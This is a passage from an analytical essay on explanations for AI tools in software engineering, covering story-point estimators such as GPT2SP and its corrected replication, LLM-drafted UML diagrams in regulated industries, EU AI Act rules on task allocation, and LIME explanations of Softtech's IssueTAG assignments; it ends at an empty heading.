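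Even as evidence of agreement, the examples are weaker than they look. Their issue numbers are consecutive, so somebody probably filed them together, and the three matching estimates may come from a single decision. The median for Titanium's 2,251 issues in the benchmark is also 5, so a person who gave every issue 5 points would have got this one right.

### The survey of practitioners

Fu and Tantithamthavorn recruited respondents through LinkedIn and Facebook and received 33 responses in two weeks. They kept 16, excluding people who had no agile experience or did not estimate story points. In the survey, which took about ten minutes, respondents read a usage scenario and saw a screenshot of an estimate with no explanation. They rated on a five-point scale how useful the estimate was and whether they trusted it. Then they saw the complete screenshot, with the highlighted words and the past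 issues, and answered the same questions again.

The share of respondents who found the estimate useful rose from 50% to 62%, or about two more people, and the share who trusted it rose from 26% to 50%, or about four more. If four respondents switched to trusting the estimate and none switched the other way, a sign test, which compares the number of switches in each direction, would give a two-sided p-value of 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The full five-point answers might show a clearer shift.

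Every respondent saw the screenshots in the same order, which makes the rise hard to interpret. People may view an estimate more favourably the second time they see it, and respondents could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for. Showing half the respondents the explained version first would have helped separate these effects from that of the explanations. The survey also had no version with irrelevant explanations, so some of the rise may have come from having more on the screen.

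The bigger problem for studying calibrated trust is that respondents never saw a wrong estimate. The screenshot showed the Titanium issue, on which the tool and the team agreed, so the survey couldn't measure whether respondents could tell right estimates from wrong ones. Respondents also didn't estimate anything themselves or choose whether to use the tool's number in a plan, so the survey measured trust but not reliance.

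The written comments suggest that some respondents wanted help judging individual estimates. One felt more comfortable deciding whether to use an estimate after seeing where it came from. Another noted that past estimates might not help with outliers that take more effort than usual. A third reported "More trust after seeing supporting information but not fully trust right now". It is sensible to use explanations to judge individual estimates, but examples that always agree with the tool are a poor basis for doing so.

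Fu and Tantithamthavorn acknowledge that findings from 16 people may not generalise and recommend a study in real working conditions. They also report that 69% of respondents would consider adopting such a tool if it were built into software like Jira.

### The replication

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of these tools by mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the team's story points and the tool's. For n issues with actual values aᵢ and predictions pᵢ,

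MAE = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − pᵢ|.

If three issues have 3, 5 and 8 points and the tool estimates 5 for each, the absolute errors are 2, 0 and 3, and the mean absolute error (MAE) is 1.67.

A useful baseline is to estimate every issue at the median of the project's past story points, ignoring the issue's text. If a tool that uses the text has a higher MAE than this baseline, its results don't show that using the text helps much.

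Fu and Tantithamthavorn reported a median MAE of 1.16 across the 16 projects, which they said was 34% to 57% better than nine other methods, including the median guess.

Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro (2022), in *Agile Effort Estimation*, had already re-tested Deep-SE on the original projects and a newer collection of 31,960 issues. Deep-SE significantly beat the median guess in only 8 of 42 cases. Adding older issues from the same company's other projects to its training data improved the estimates for 5 of 18 projects and worsened them for 12. However, they cite one earlier study, on 4,727 user stories from a healthcare data company, in which Deep-SE beat the simple baselines by a small margin.

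In a second report with the same main title, Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro (2022) tried to reproduce the GPT2SP results from the published code. They found that an error in the MAE calculation had made the tool look more accurate than it was. They corrected the code and reran the tests. Some of the resulting MAEs are below, with the median across projects calculated from their figures.

| | GPT2SP | Deep-SE | Always guessing the median |
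|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium | 2.35 | 2.09 | 2.04 |
| Jira Software | 1.57 | 1.70 | 2.31 |
| Data Management | 5.39 | 5.86 | 6.19 |
| Moodle | 8.38 | 7.89 | 6.59 |
| Median across the 16 projects | 2.07 | 1.90 | 2.18 |
| Number of projects with the lowest MAE | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Always guessing the median had the lowest error in 8 of the 16 projects, while GPT2SP had the lowest in 5. Compared with the median guess alone, GPT2SP had a lower error in 6 projects, and the difference was statistically significant in 3. GPT2SP had a lower error than guessing the mean in 14 projects, but this is a weaker test because a few very large issues can pull the mean far above the typical value.

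GPT2SP did better in the replication when measured by median absolute error, which is the middle error instead of the average one. It beat the median guess in 13 of the 16 projects. On Titanium, its median error was 1.45 points, against 2.00 for the median guess. Part of this advantage may come from GPT2SP outputting fractions, such as 4.3, that a team wouldn't use. But its smaller median error and larger average error suggest that it was often close and occasionally missed by a lot. A good explanation would help users of such a tool spot the big misses.

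In the survey, explanations raised trust in a tool whose published accuracy was wrong. On the project in the screenshot, the tool had a higher average error than giving every issue the same number. Nothing in the explanations could have revealed this. The word weights show how a model got from the text to its estimate, and they can look just as plausible for a poor model as for a good one. The search for past issues leaves out those that disagree with the estimate. The panel could have shown the tool's average error on the project beside that of the median guess. That would have helped people decide how much to trust the tool overall, although it wouldn't have told them which estimates to doubt.

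Fu and Tantithamthavorn accepted the correction to the code and merged it into their repository. They don't appear to have published any other reply, and the journal version dated February 2023 still gives 1.16. The replication appeared in 2024 in the *Reproducibility Studies and Negative Results (RENE) Track* of SANER, a software engineering conference. In their 2026 study of language models, Shetty and colleagues still credit GPT2SP with state-of-the-art performance and don't mention the error.

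### Newer estimators

Maha, Rahman and Roy (2026), in *Agile Story-Point Estimation*, left GPT2SP out of their comparisons because of the error. Their own tool finds the two to four past issues in the project whose text is most similar to the new issue's. It then gives these issues and their story points to Llama 3.2, a small language model, with instructions to compare the issues and stay close to the earlier values.

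This search looks for similar text and ignores story points, so the examples it finds can have different points. One test issue in the Spring XD project was to update a Hadoop data library. The three most similar past issues were also updates to that library, and the team had given them 8, 3 and 1 points. A developer who sees that spread has good reason to doubt any single estimate. The model also receives the examples as input, so they probably explain its estimate more faithfully than examples found afterwards would, though the model could still ignore them.

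The estimates themselves were no better than before. Across 23 projects, Maha and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement over four earlier methods, one of them Deep-SE. They appear to have chosen the tool's settings on the same issues they tested it on, which would have flattered the results. On Moodle the error fell to 2.14, from 3.55 for Deep-SE. On Titanium it was 2.85 or 2.87, depending on how the tool measured similarity, while the median guess scored 2.53 on the same collection. (That collection is newer than the one behind the table above, so the two sets of Titanium figures aren't comparable.)

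The Hadoop example shows why similar text may not be enough to estimate story points. Three library updates had almost the same wording, but one had eight times the story points of another. Tawosi and colleagues had drawn the same conclusion from their work on Deep-SE. If they are right, better retrieval won't improve accuracy much, but showing users how much the story points of similar issues differ could still be worthwhile. Maha and colleagues suggest that developers could use the retrieved issues in planning meetings, but they haven't tested this with developers.

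In comparative learning, developers say which of two issues needs more effort, and a model learns from their answers. Developers tend to find this easier than choosing a number. According to Shetty and colleagues, who cite a 2025 study by Khan and others, training on these comparisons worked slightly better than training on story points, with an average correlation with the teams' values of 0.33 instead of 0.32.

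Shetty and colleagues also asked four large language models to make such comparisons. The best, DeepSeek-V3.2, picked the larger issue 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its accuracy rose to 74% when it estimated each issue separately and the researchers compared the two numbers. A comparison such as "this is bigger than that ticket you did in May" is a natural way to explain an estimate to a developer, and it is easy to check. On these figures, such a statement from the best model would contradict the team's own story points more than a third of the time.

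When Shetty and colleagues gave DeepSeek five past issues that covered the project's range of story points, the average correlation between its estimates and the teams' values rose from 0.38 to 0.45. That is a real gain from very little data, but a correlation of 0.45 still accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Correlation also ignores errors of scale, so a model whose estimates were always double the teams' values would have a perfect correlation and a large MAE. They report neither MAE nor a comparison with the median guess, so it isn't clear whether these models would do better than GPT2SP on the test that exposed its weakness.

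As a next step, they suggest prompting models to write out their reasoning, which would give developers more to read than a number. There doesn't yet appear to be a study in which developers had to decide which explained story point estimates to use when some were close to the team's figure and others were far from it.

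## Turning requirements into design models in regulated industries

A design diagram is easier to check than a new story point estimate, at least in principle, because developers can compare it with the written requirements. Engineers in fields such as aviation and medical devices draw these diagrams before programming starts, and AI tools can now draft one in minutes. In interviews, engineers who have tried the tools complain that checking a draft can take longer than drawing the diagram themselves, and they ask for explanations.

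### What the tools draw and what they leave out

Most of the tools use the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software design. A class diagram has a box for each kind of object in the system and lines showing how they relate. A sequence diagram lists, in order, the messages that parts of the system send each other.

Take an invented infusion pump with two requirements.

- R1: If the line becomes blocked, the pump shall pause and sound an alarm.
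- R2: If nobody responds to the alarm within 30 seconds, the pump shall alert the nurses' station.

Suppose a tool draws a sequence diagram with three messages. The sensor reports a blockage to the controller, the controller sounds the alarm, and after 60 seconds the controller alerts the nurses' station. A reviewer who checks each message against the requirements will find the wrong delay, because the diagram shows "60 seconds". The missing pause is harder to notice, because the diagram has no message for it. To find it, the reviewer has to start from R1 and look in the diagram for everything R1 requires.

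A design model can be syntactically correct and still leave out requirements. All the class diagrams that researchers generated with *NOMAD* (2025), a system built on large language models, were syntactically correct, so the researchers listed only errors in meaning: missing, superfluous or misrepresented classes. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) reports that earlier studies commonly found unsupported, missing or contradictory elements. In one of those studies, on 28 real requirements documents, completeness and correctness fell significantly when the requirements were ambiguous. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 added elements that short user stories hadn't mentioned.

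According to *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs* (2026), most language models leave out the classes that a system needs for its own operation, such as permission control, logging and exception handling. The requirements don't explicitly mention these classes, so even a reviewer who goes through them line by line would notice the omission only if they knew what such systems normally need.

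### The interviews

Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement*, interviewed ten requirements engineers for 90 to 120 minutes each. The engineers worked in aerospace, automotive, medical devices, energy, telecoms and industrial automation. Seven were using tools such as DiagramGPT, Eraser.io and ChatGPT to draft diagrams, and three had stopped. They liked the tools' speed, and some used them to cope with a growing number of requirements.

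Nine of the ten complained that the outputs were opaque. Participants from every field reported extensive manual checking. A telecoms engineer's team planned two weeks for a design phase and took nearly six. An engineer in industrial automation said the team spent more time double-checking the outputs than the work would have taken by hand. Some organisations added a formal "Tool Output Validation" phase to their project plans.

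One energy engineer's team didn't show AI-generated diagrams to outside stakeholders "because we can't explain them properly". Within teams, unclear diagrams led to arguments when one engineer assumed the output was right and another questioned it. Managers were happier, although one automotive engineer pointed out that they don't use the diagrams.

Participants also worried about compliance. In medical software, a tool had filled in a default for how long an alert could go unanswered before it was sent to someone else. Shah and colleagues write that undetected errors often led to production failures, but the quotations they give describe failures that could have happened, and in one case manual review caught the flaw.

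The teams' main workaround was to trace each part of a diagram back to the requirements by hand. Several kept a traceability matrix, a table that links every requirement to the parts of the design that fulfil it. An automotive team compared the tool's diagram with a reference diagram that its engineers had drawn. This is a good way to find omissions, but the tool saves little work if engineers have to draw the diagram anyway. The same team logged errors by type and tried rewording the requirements, with inconsistent results. Other teams held review meetings with designers and safety experts.

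Participants most wanted automatic source tracing, so that clicking a component would show the requirement it came from. They also asked for reasons given in their own field's terms, tools adapted to its vocabulary and architectures, and checks that flag compliance gaps while the tool is drafting.

### Which complaints would an accurate tool remove?

Shah and colleagues attribute the delays to the lack of explanations, not to the tools themselves. But much of their evidence points to a simpler cause, that the diagrams were wrong. They list missing system elements, oversimplified behaviour and no error handling under opaque outputs. Explaining a diagram with these faults would not fix it. Two of the three people who had given up on the tools, both quoted at length, mainly objected to how poorly the tools performed. One said that they "miss fail-safes, ignore timing constraints, and don't consider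 real-world interactions".

The interview design may have led engineers to describe bad outputs as explainability problems. The researchers asked participants about challenges arising from non-explainable outputs, and set their high-level categories before analysing the answers. An engineer annoyed by a bad diagram would naturally have mentioned it in response to that question.

One way to separate the two causes is to imagine that the diagrams were always right.

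| Complaint | If the diagrams were accurate |
|---|---|
| The tool left out a pause that the requirement clearly stated | Disappears |
| The tool took a power grid's load balancer for the kind that distributes network traffic | Disappears |
| Engineers had to redo diagrams from scratch | Disappears |
| Engineers check every diagram against a safety standard | Remains, but they find less to fix |
| Colleagues read the same diagram differently | Partly remains |
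| The team can't justify a diagram to outsiders | Remains |
| Engineers can't accept a proposed change without a reason | Remains |

A team would still have to check each diagram, because they can't tell whether it is accurate just by looking at it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that regulated industries can't skip validation. A good explanation could make each check quicker, but the length of the six-week design phase probably had more to do with what the engineers found when they checked.

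Explanations can still expose some errors. If the medical tool had listed its default waiting time as an assumption, an engineer would have had a good chance of spotting it. Explanations are less useful for finding what a tool omits than what it adds. A tool that never detected the pause has no reason for leaving it out, and a language model asked about the omission afterwards may make one up.

The teams' distrust seems to have been justified. One participant said that colleagues had become more sceptical over time, as they should when a tool keeps making mistakes. But they came to treat every output as a rough draft because they could not tell which parts to doubt. In the terms used earlier, their overall trust may have been about right while their discrimination was close to zero.

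Shah and colleagues based all of this on the recollections of ten people they recruited through LinkedIn. They didn't watch anyone work or measure how many errors the diagrams contained. They report that new themes stopped appearing after six interviews, and that two researchers who coded the transcripts separately agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports their account of what the participants said, but the study can't show that explanations would have saved time, because it didn't include a comparison with a tool that gave them. The interviews also predate current models, which may well leave out less.

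### Why a link to the requirement differs from a stated reason

Suppose the engineer asks why the infusion pump waits 60 seconds before alerting the nurses' station. With a tool that gives written reasons, the engineer might read that a longer delay prevents false alarms. That sounds sensible, but the engineer can judge only whether it is plausible. A tool with source tracing would open R2, where the engineer reads "30 seconds" and sees the mistake.

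A link from the diagram to the requirement lets an engineer compare the two without knowing how the model works, whereas a reason given by the tool is useful only if it accurately describes how the tool produced the diagram.

The risk is that a justification is more persuasive when it cites a standard by name, whether or not the standard supports it. As an example of a good justification, one participant, an engineer in industrial automation, wanted the tool to say that a step might look unnecessary but that "in IEC 61131-3 systems, redundancy is required for safety verification". IEC 61131-3 is a standard for the programming languages of industrial controllers, so a careful reader would want to see the clause that requires redundancy before accepting that claim.

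Links from the diagram to the requirements don't reveal omissions, because a missing component can't be clicked. To reveal them, the tool also has to list the requirements that no part of the diagram links to. For the pump, even this list would miss the omitted pause. R1 requires both a pause and an alarm, and since the alarm is in the diagram, R1 would count as covered. The tool would have to split R1 into two demands and link each one separately. Links also can't reveal a need that nobody wrote down, such as logging.

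Some evidence from medicine supports helping people check an output. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a case study of a tool that predicts patients' risk of a medical condition, clinicians were willing to trust predictions once they could investigate and evaluate them in detail. The finding is about willingness to trust, so it doesn't show that the clinicians rejected the wrong predictions.

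Another option is to explain faults instead of outputs. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* describes MCeT, a tool that uses language models to compare a sequence diagram with the requirements text and explain where the diagram is inaccurate or incomplete. A message such as "R1 requires a pause, but the diagram has none" would direct the engineer to the omission, and anyone could check it in seconds. However, the tool can miss faults, and an engineer who gets a clean report may stop looking for them.

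Comparing several drafts might help too. Abbasi and colleagues' prototype drafts acceptance criteria with different language models and shows the outputs side by side. A reader could see that one draft includes a pause and another doesn't, but the comparison wouldn't reveal a pause that every model left out. The team plans to compare assisted and manual work on 20 user stories, measuring errors as well as time, which the interviews couldn't do.

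### How reliable are automatic links?

Software that recovers trace links automatically usually looks for similar meaning in two texts, so it misses links between texts that share little wording. *Enhancing Requirements Traceability Link Recovery* (2026) gives the example of the requirement "All sensitive operations must be authenticated" and a candidate use case in which a user logs in with a six-digit code sent to a mobile phone. A person can see the connection at once, but the steps of the use case share almost no words with the requirement.

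Researchers measure such tools by precision (P), the share of proposed links that are right, and recall (R), the share of true links that the tool finds. They combine the two as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

*UserTrace* (2025) links user-level requirements to program code. On the best of its three test projects, 44% of its links were right and it found 30% of the true ones, for an F1 of 0.36. Its F1 was 0.18 on another project and 0.15 on the third, where an older method scored 0.19. With links this inaccurate, an engineer who clicked on a component would usually land on the wrong requirement.

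Linking a diagram to its own requirements should be easier, because the tool draws the diagram from that text. Wrong links are also less dangerous than wrong reasons, since the engineer can usually see that the requirement has nothing to do with the component. They still waste time, and a missing link can lead someone to search for an omission that doesn't exist. *SoK* (2026), a survey of traceability research, warns that researchers often optimise links for statistical performance without defining who will use them, and that such links take effort to maintain but add little.

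Requirements classifiers, a related kind of tool, label each requirement, for example as ambiguous or clear. Shah and colleagues cite work on explainable classifiers in the railway and automotive industries that reported gains in efficiency and compliance, but add that even successful deployments needed a lot of manual checking. An engineer can judge a single label by reading the requirement, so an explanation adds little. The bigger danger is that the tool labels an ambiguous requirement as clear, because engineers may not look at it again. No recent study appears to have tested whether explanations help engineers catch these errors.

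### What safety standards and EU law demand

Participants mentioned ISO 26262 for functional safety in road vehicles, ISO 13485 for quality management of medical devices, and DO-178C for airborne software. Shah and colleagues conclude that explainability is mandatory in regulated industries, but participants described only having to show that a design meets its requirements and the relevant standard. A team can do that with a diagram it has checked by hand, whether a person or a tool drew it. No quoted participant cited a clause that requires a drafting tool to give reasons. Source tracing would directly help teams provide the evidence auditors want, and written reasons would help less.

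The EU's AI Act probably doesn't require explanations from diagram tools either. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" AI, which means certain safety components of regulated products and the uses listed in Annex III. An engineer's drafting tool isn't normally part of the product. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, also makes clear that software intended solely for user assistance, automation or convenience has no safety function.

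Tools that assign work to developers are more likely to be high-risk. Point 4(b) of Annex III covers AI systems intended "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this includes allocation by inferred productivity, response times or performance ratings, but not by availability, location or a required professional qualification. The Commission is concerned that people given complex and visible assignments may advance while those given repetitive ones may not.

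None of the European Commission's examples for point 4(b) comes from a software team. The closest, on its *Employment* page, is a high-risk system that a law firm uses to score associates on billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness to emails, and then to allocate client matters by score. A tool that sends each bug to the developer who has closed similar ones fastest looks much the same, and the law firm Ropes & Gray also counts systems that assign work by predicted productivity as high-risk. A tool that uses only a list of component owners and their calendars is probably outside the category, as is one that routes bugs to whole teams, since the guidelines refer to individual allocation.

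Many assignment tools fall between these cases because they learn from records of who fixed similar bugs, which show both relevant experience and individual behaviour. A tool that ranks named developers by how well they handled past work seems closer to the law firm's system than to a check of qualifications.

Having a manager approve each assignment wouldn't take a tool out of the high-risk category. Providers can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but Article 6, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, denies it to any Annex III system that profiles people, and scoring developers on past performance may well count as profiling. Tools that make truly optional suggestions have a better chance of avoiding the category. The Commission says point 4(b) doesn't cover a system that suggests busy areas to couriers, who can ignore the suggestions without penalty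 and without anyone recording their choice.

These rules don't apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components. Most tools already in use by the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The guidelines were a draft for consultation. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. High-risk systems will need human oversight and will have to perform accurately and as intended. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, all but one of the harmonised technical standards for meeting these requirements were still in development.

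## Issue assignment at Softtech: explanations of right and wrong assignments

When a tool assigns an issue report to a team, the correct team is usually known within days, because a team that can't fix the problem passes the report to one that can. Researchers can then compare people's trust in right assignments with their trust in wrong ones. Softtech, a software company owned by Turkey's largest private bank, IsBank, made this comparison possible by deploying an assignment tool called IssueTAG in January 2018 and later explaining the tool's choices.

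### A tool that assigns every report

*Automated Issue Assignment* (Aktas and Yilmaz, 2020) describes IssueTAG and its first 18 months. Softtech receives about 350 reports a day about failing screens, cash machines and other banking software. Help desk clerks at the bank write them in Turkish after talking to whoever had the problem. Before IssueTAG, the clerks also chose which of about 50 development teams should get each report, using spreadsheets that matched keywords to teams. Teams often sent wrongly assigned reports back to the help desk, and some bounced back and forth until somebody found the right team.

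IssueTAG uses the one-line summary and description in an issue report. It gives each word a value, called tf-idf, which is high if the word is frequent in this report and rare in others. For each team, a linear classifier multiplies every word's value by a coefficient learned from past reports and adds up the results. IssueTAG assigns the report to the team with the highest total.

On reports from December 2017, this classifier picked the right team 80% of the time. Always choosing the busiest team would have been right 12% of the time. Accuracy depended heavily on how recent the training data was. A classifier trained on the previous month's reports averaged 73%, compared with 52% for one trained on a single month from a year earlier. Training on a full year of reports gave 82%, so Softtech retrains the classifier every month on the last 12 months of reports.

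Newer tools may be much more accurate. In *TianoForge* (2026), the language model GPT-5.5 assigned bugs in an open-source firmware project with 97.3% accuracy, although the test seems to have included only 37 reports.

Softtech introduced IssueTAG gradually. For three months, clerks could press a button to see the tool's choice and then accept or change it. After that, the tool assigned every report, and clerks could no longer change its choices. Ericsson's bug-routing tool, by contrast, leaves reports it is less confident about to people.

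### Less accurate, but faster

Average daily accuracy fell from 86.4% under the clerks to 83.1% under IssueTAG. The clerks' average includes a slump of about two and a half months, after the bank moved part of its core system off its mainframes and three new teams took over the work of one. After the clerks recovered and before the tool launched, they got 87.9% right, so the real loss was probably closer to five points.

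Even so, the average time to close a report fell from 3.26 days in the two months before the launch to 2.61 days in the two months after. IssueTAG wasn't the only cause, because at the same time Softtech's teams began passing wrongly assigned reports straight to the right team instead of returning them to the help desk. This was often easy, because IssueTAG tended to mix up related teams, which knew each other's work. Reassigned reports went through about as many further teams as before (1.49 on average, down from 1.50), which suggests that cutting out the help desk saved more time than the tool's assignments did.

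Closing times also vary for other reasons. *Issue Report Validation in an Industrial Context* (Yilmaz, 2023) reports an average closing time of 3.91 days for reports that Softtech's teams did not return. That is longer than the average before IssueTAG, though the two studies may have counted different reports.

The time clerks saved is easier to credit to the tool. A clerk took about 30 seconds to choose a team, which at 8,000 reports a month adds up to about five person-months a year.

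Thirty application support staff deal with the tool's mistakes. They work inside the development teams and see each report first. Fourteen of them volunteered for a survey. Eleven agreed that the assignments were trustworthy, and all 14 would recommend the tool to other companies. One complained of delays when the tool picked the wrong team and nobody knew the right one, or when the right team refused the report. One in six of the reports staff receive belongs to another team, so they have a fair complaint, although Aktas and Yilmaz attribute some of the criticism to unrealistic hopes of a perfect tool.

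Shortly after the launch, staff began phoning to ask why their teams had received certain reports, especially ones that belonged elsewhere. A later paper by Aktas and Yilmaz (2022), *Using Screenshot Attachments in Issue Reports for Triaging*, adds that wrong assignments could hurt a team's score card. Callers with misassigned reports had already spotted the error and wanted somebody to account for it. An explanation can do that well without helping anyone notice the next mistake.

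### How LIME explains an assignment

Softtech's explanations come from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME needs only a model's outputs, so it works on almost any classifier.

In an invented example, a clerk files the report "ATM rejected card after customer changed daily limit on mobile". Without "after" and "on", the report has eight words, and IssueTAG assigns it to the cards team. LIME then explains the assignment as follows.

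1. Make thousands of copies of the report (5,000 by default) and delete words from each at random. The program draws how many words to delete, then which ones.
2. Run every copy through the classifier and record its score for the cards team.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original report.
4. Fit a small linear model that predicts the scores from the words left in each copy, using at most six words.
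5. Show those six words as bars, with positive values for words that favour the cards team and negative values for words that count against it.

The table gives a few copies, with invented scores and the closeness weights that LIME's default settings produce.

| Words deleted | Closeness weight | Score for the cards team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| card | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| mobile | 0.97 | 0.80 |
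| ATM, card, daily, limit | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Everything except "customer" | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Removing "card" lowers the score, so "card" gets a positive value. Removing "mobile" raises the score, perhaps because that word suggests the mobile banking team, so "mobile" gets a negative value.

Formally, the explanation of a report x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ],

where

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))².

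- f(z) is the classifier's score for an altered copy z.
- g is a candidate explanation, and G is the set of all candidates, here linear models. The list z′ has a 1 for each word still in the copy and a 0 for each deleted word, so g(z′) adds up the values of the remaining words.
- πₓ(z) is the copy's closeness weight.
- L is the total squared error of g as an imitation of the classifier, with close copies counting for more.
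- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text it is zero if g uses no more than K words and infinite if it uses more. Softtech set K to 6.
- "argmin" means that LIME looks for the g with the lowest total.

The closeness weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If a copy is missing s of the original's d words, D = 1 − √(1 − s/d). Finding the best six words exactly would take too long, so LIME selects six with Lasso, a standard shortcut, and then fits their values by least squares.

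These explanations are probably quite faithful to IssueTAG. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) worked out what LIME returns for a linear classifier that uses tf-idf. When LIME uses many altered copies of a text and gives them nearly equal closeness weights, each word's value is about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient and its tf-idf value. However, their analysis leaves out the limit on the number of words in an explanation, and LIME's results can change between runs or with its settings.

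The result also suggests that Softtech hardly needed LIME. A linear classifier already has a coefficient for every pair of word and team, although Aktas and Yilmaz describe theirs as unreadable. Multiplying the coefficients by the tf-idf values and listing the six largest products would have given the exact contributions without randomly deleting words.

LIME is more useful when the model is not linear. In the thesis *Investigating model explanation of bug report assignment recommenders*, Omee (2022) applied it to tools that included random forests and neural networks. Omee recommends showing the result as a word cloud, based on analysis rather than a user test.

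### What people made of 130 assignments

The same 14 support staff judged the explanations. For each person, Aktas and Yilmaz randomly picked ten assignments the person had handled in the previous week, or all five for two people who had only five. Of the 130 assignments, 13 were wrong, compared with about 22 expected at IssueTAG's usual accuracy. In a questionnaire, staff saw the report, the assigned team and the six words with their values for each assignment, then answered whether the explanation helped them understand the assignment and how trustworthy the assignment was.

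Participants found all but seven of the 130 explanations (95%) helpful, so at least six of the 13 wrong assignments came with an explanation that a participant found helpful.

| Rating of the assignment | Right assignments (117) | Wrong assignments (13) | All (130) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy or very trustworthy | 109 (93%) | 10 (77%) | 119 |
| Not sure | 8 (7%) | 2 (15%) | 10 |
| Untrustworthy | 0 | 1 (8%) | 1 |

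Discrimination was therefore about 16 percentage points (93% minus 77%). The assignments that people trusted were only slightly more likely to be right than assignments overall (92% of 119, compared with 90% of 130). Doubt was more informative, since 3 of the 11 assignments (27%) that people did not call trustworthy were wrong. But if Softtech had rechecked only those 11, it would have missed 10 of the 13 errors.

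Even this weak discrimination could be due to chance. If trust had nothing to do with correctness, a split at least this uneven would arise about 8% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.08). The test also treats the 130 ratings as independent, but they came from 14 people, some of whom may give higher ratings than others, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

It is also unclear whether the explanations produced the 16 points, because nobody rated assignments without them. The questionnaire included the full text of each report, and experienced staff might have done as well or better by reading that alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared people with and without explanations on other tasks, and found that explanations made them more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right.

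### Why the wrong assignments looked right

Aktas and Yilmaz think the participants would have made the same or similar mistakes themselves, because the reports lacked information. If so, the mistakes were mostly due to the reports, and an explanation made only of words from a report can't show what information is missing from it.

Their later paper gives this reading some support. About 68% of reports came with attachments, mostly screenshots, which IssueTAG ignores. It assigned 80% of the reports with attachments correctly, compared with 88% of those without. Reports with attachments also had fewer words. One misassigned report gave a screen code that had never appeared in an earlier report. Its screenshot showed a general "page not found" error, but the titles of the open tabs pointed to the retail loans module. Neither IssueTAG nor a person could have known that from the text alone.

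But missing screenshots seem to explain only a small part of the errors. When Aktas and Yilmaz added text from the screenshots, accuracy on those reports rose from 84.3% to 85.8%, which removed about one error in ten. They never directly tested whether people would make the same mistakes, for instance by asking participants to assign the reports to teams without seeing IssueTAG's choice.

The participants may also have known which assignments were wrong, because they had handled them the week before. Someone who had redirected a report a few days earlier and still called the assignment trustworthy must have meant something like "reasonable, given the text". The questionnaire had no question about whether the assignment was right or whether the person would pass the report on. On this reading, the ratings measure how understandable the mistakes were and are only weak evidence of whether staff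 would have acted on the assignments.

Some of the 13 assignments marked as wrong may have been right. Softtech treats the team that closes a report as the correct one. If two teams have to work on a problem, the last one usually closes the report, so a good first assignment counts as an error.

A better study would use reports that the participants hadn't seen and hide the right answer. In *Studying the explanations for the automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues*, Ledel and Herbold (2022) planned something similar for a simpler task, deciding whether an issue is a bug. Three raters would judge explanations for 3,092 issues without seeing the correct label, to test whether correct predictions come with better explanations. If they do, a poor explanation is a reason to doubt the prediction.

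### Explaining the runner-up

Only one of the 130 assignments was rated "untrustworthy", and it was wrong. Its explanation gave a large negative value to "telegram", a term the bank uses when creating a credit account. The participant who rated it objected that the word was important in the report and should have counted in favour of the assignment.

Aktas and Yilmaz then ran LIME on the classifier's second choice, which was the right team. In that explanation, "telegram" had the largest positive value. They suggest that if the participant had seen both explanations, she could have picked the right team herself.

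The second explanation helps because staff have to choose between teams, and a negative value shows that a word counts against one team without showing which team it favours. In the invented report about the cash machine, a reader who sees "mobile" counting against the cards team might ignore it. A reader who also sees it as the strongest evidence for the mobile banking team would have reason to ask whether the fault lies in the card system or in the app where the customer changed the limit, which staff can answer. The second explanation resembles the contrastive answer for release plans, which compares the chosen plan with the one the user expected.

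Ribeiro and colleagues had already explained several candidate answers at once, but for a different purpose. An image classifier gave a picture of an acoustic guitar a 32% chance of showing an electric guitar and a 24% chance of showing an acoustic one. LIME showed that the classifier had predicted an electric guitar because of the fretboard. They wrote that this "enhances trust in the classifier (even if the top predicted class is wrong)", because the mistake was reasonable. That may be fair for someone deciding whether to use the classifier, but someone acting on a single prediction needs to notice when it is wrong, and an understandable mistake is harder to notice.

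LIME can also lower trust when a model relies on something plainly irrelevant. In another of their experiments, they deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow in the background, so it learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing ten of its predictions, and 3 still did after seeing the explanations. IssueTAG's mistakes are harder to recognize than this one, because words such as "card" and "limit" may be relevant to the team that wrongly receives the report.

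The telegram case is a single example that the researchers examined knowing the right answer, so it can't show how often a second explanation would help. A second explanation might also do harm, because five out of six assignments are right and a convincing explanation for the runner-up could lead people to reject some of them. Showing the second explanation only when the two teams' scores are close would limit that risk. Softtech could test the idea by showing half its staff both explanations and counting how many right and wrong assignments each group accepted.

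### Monitoring accuracy

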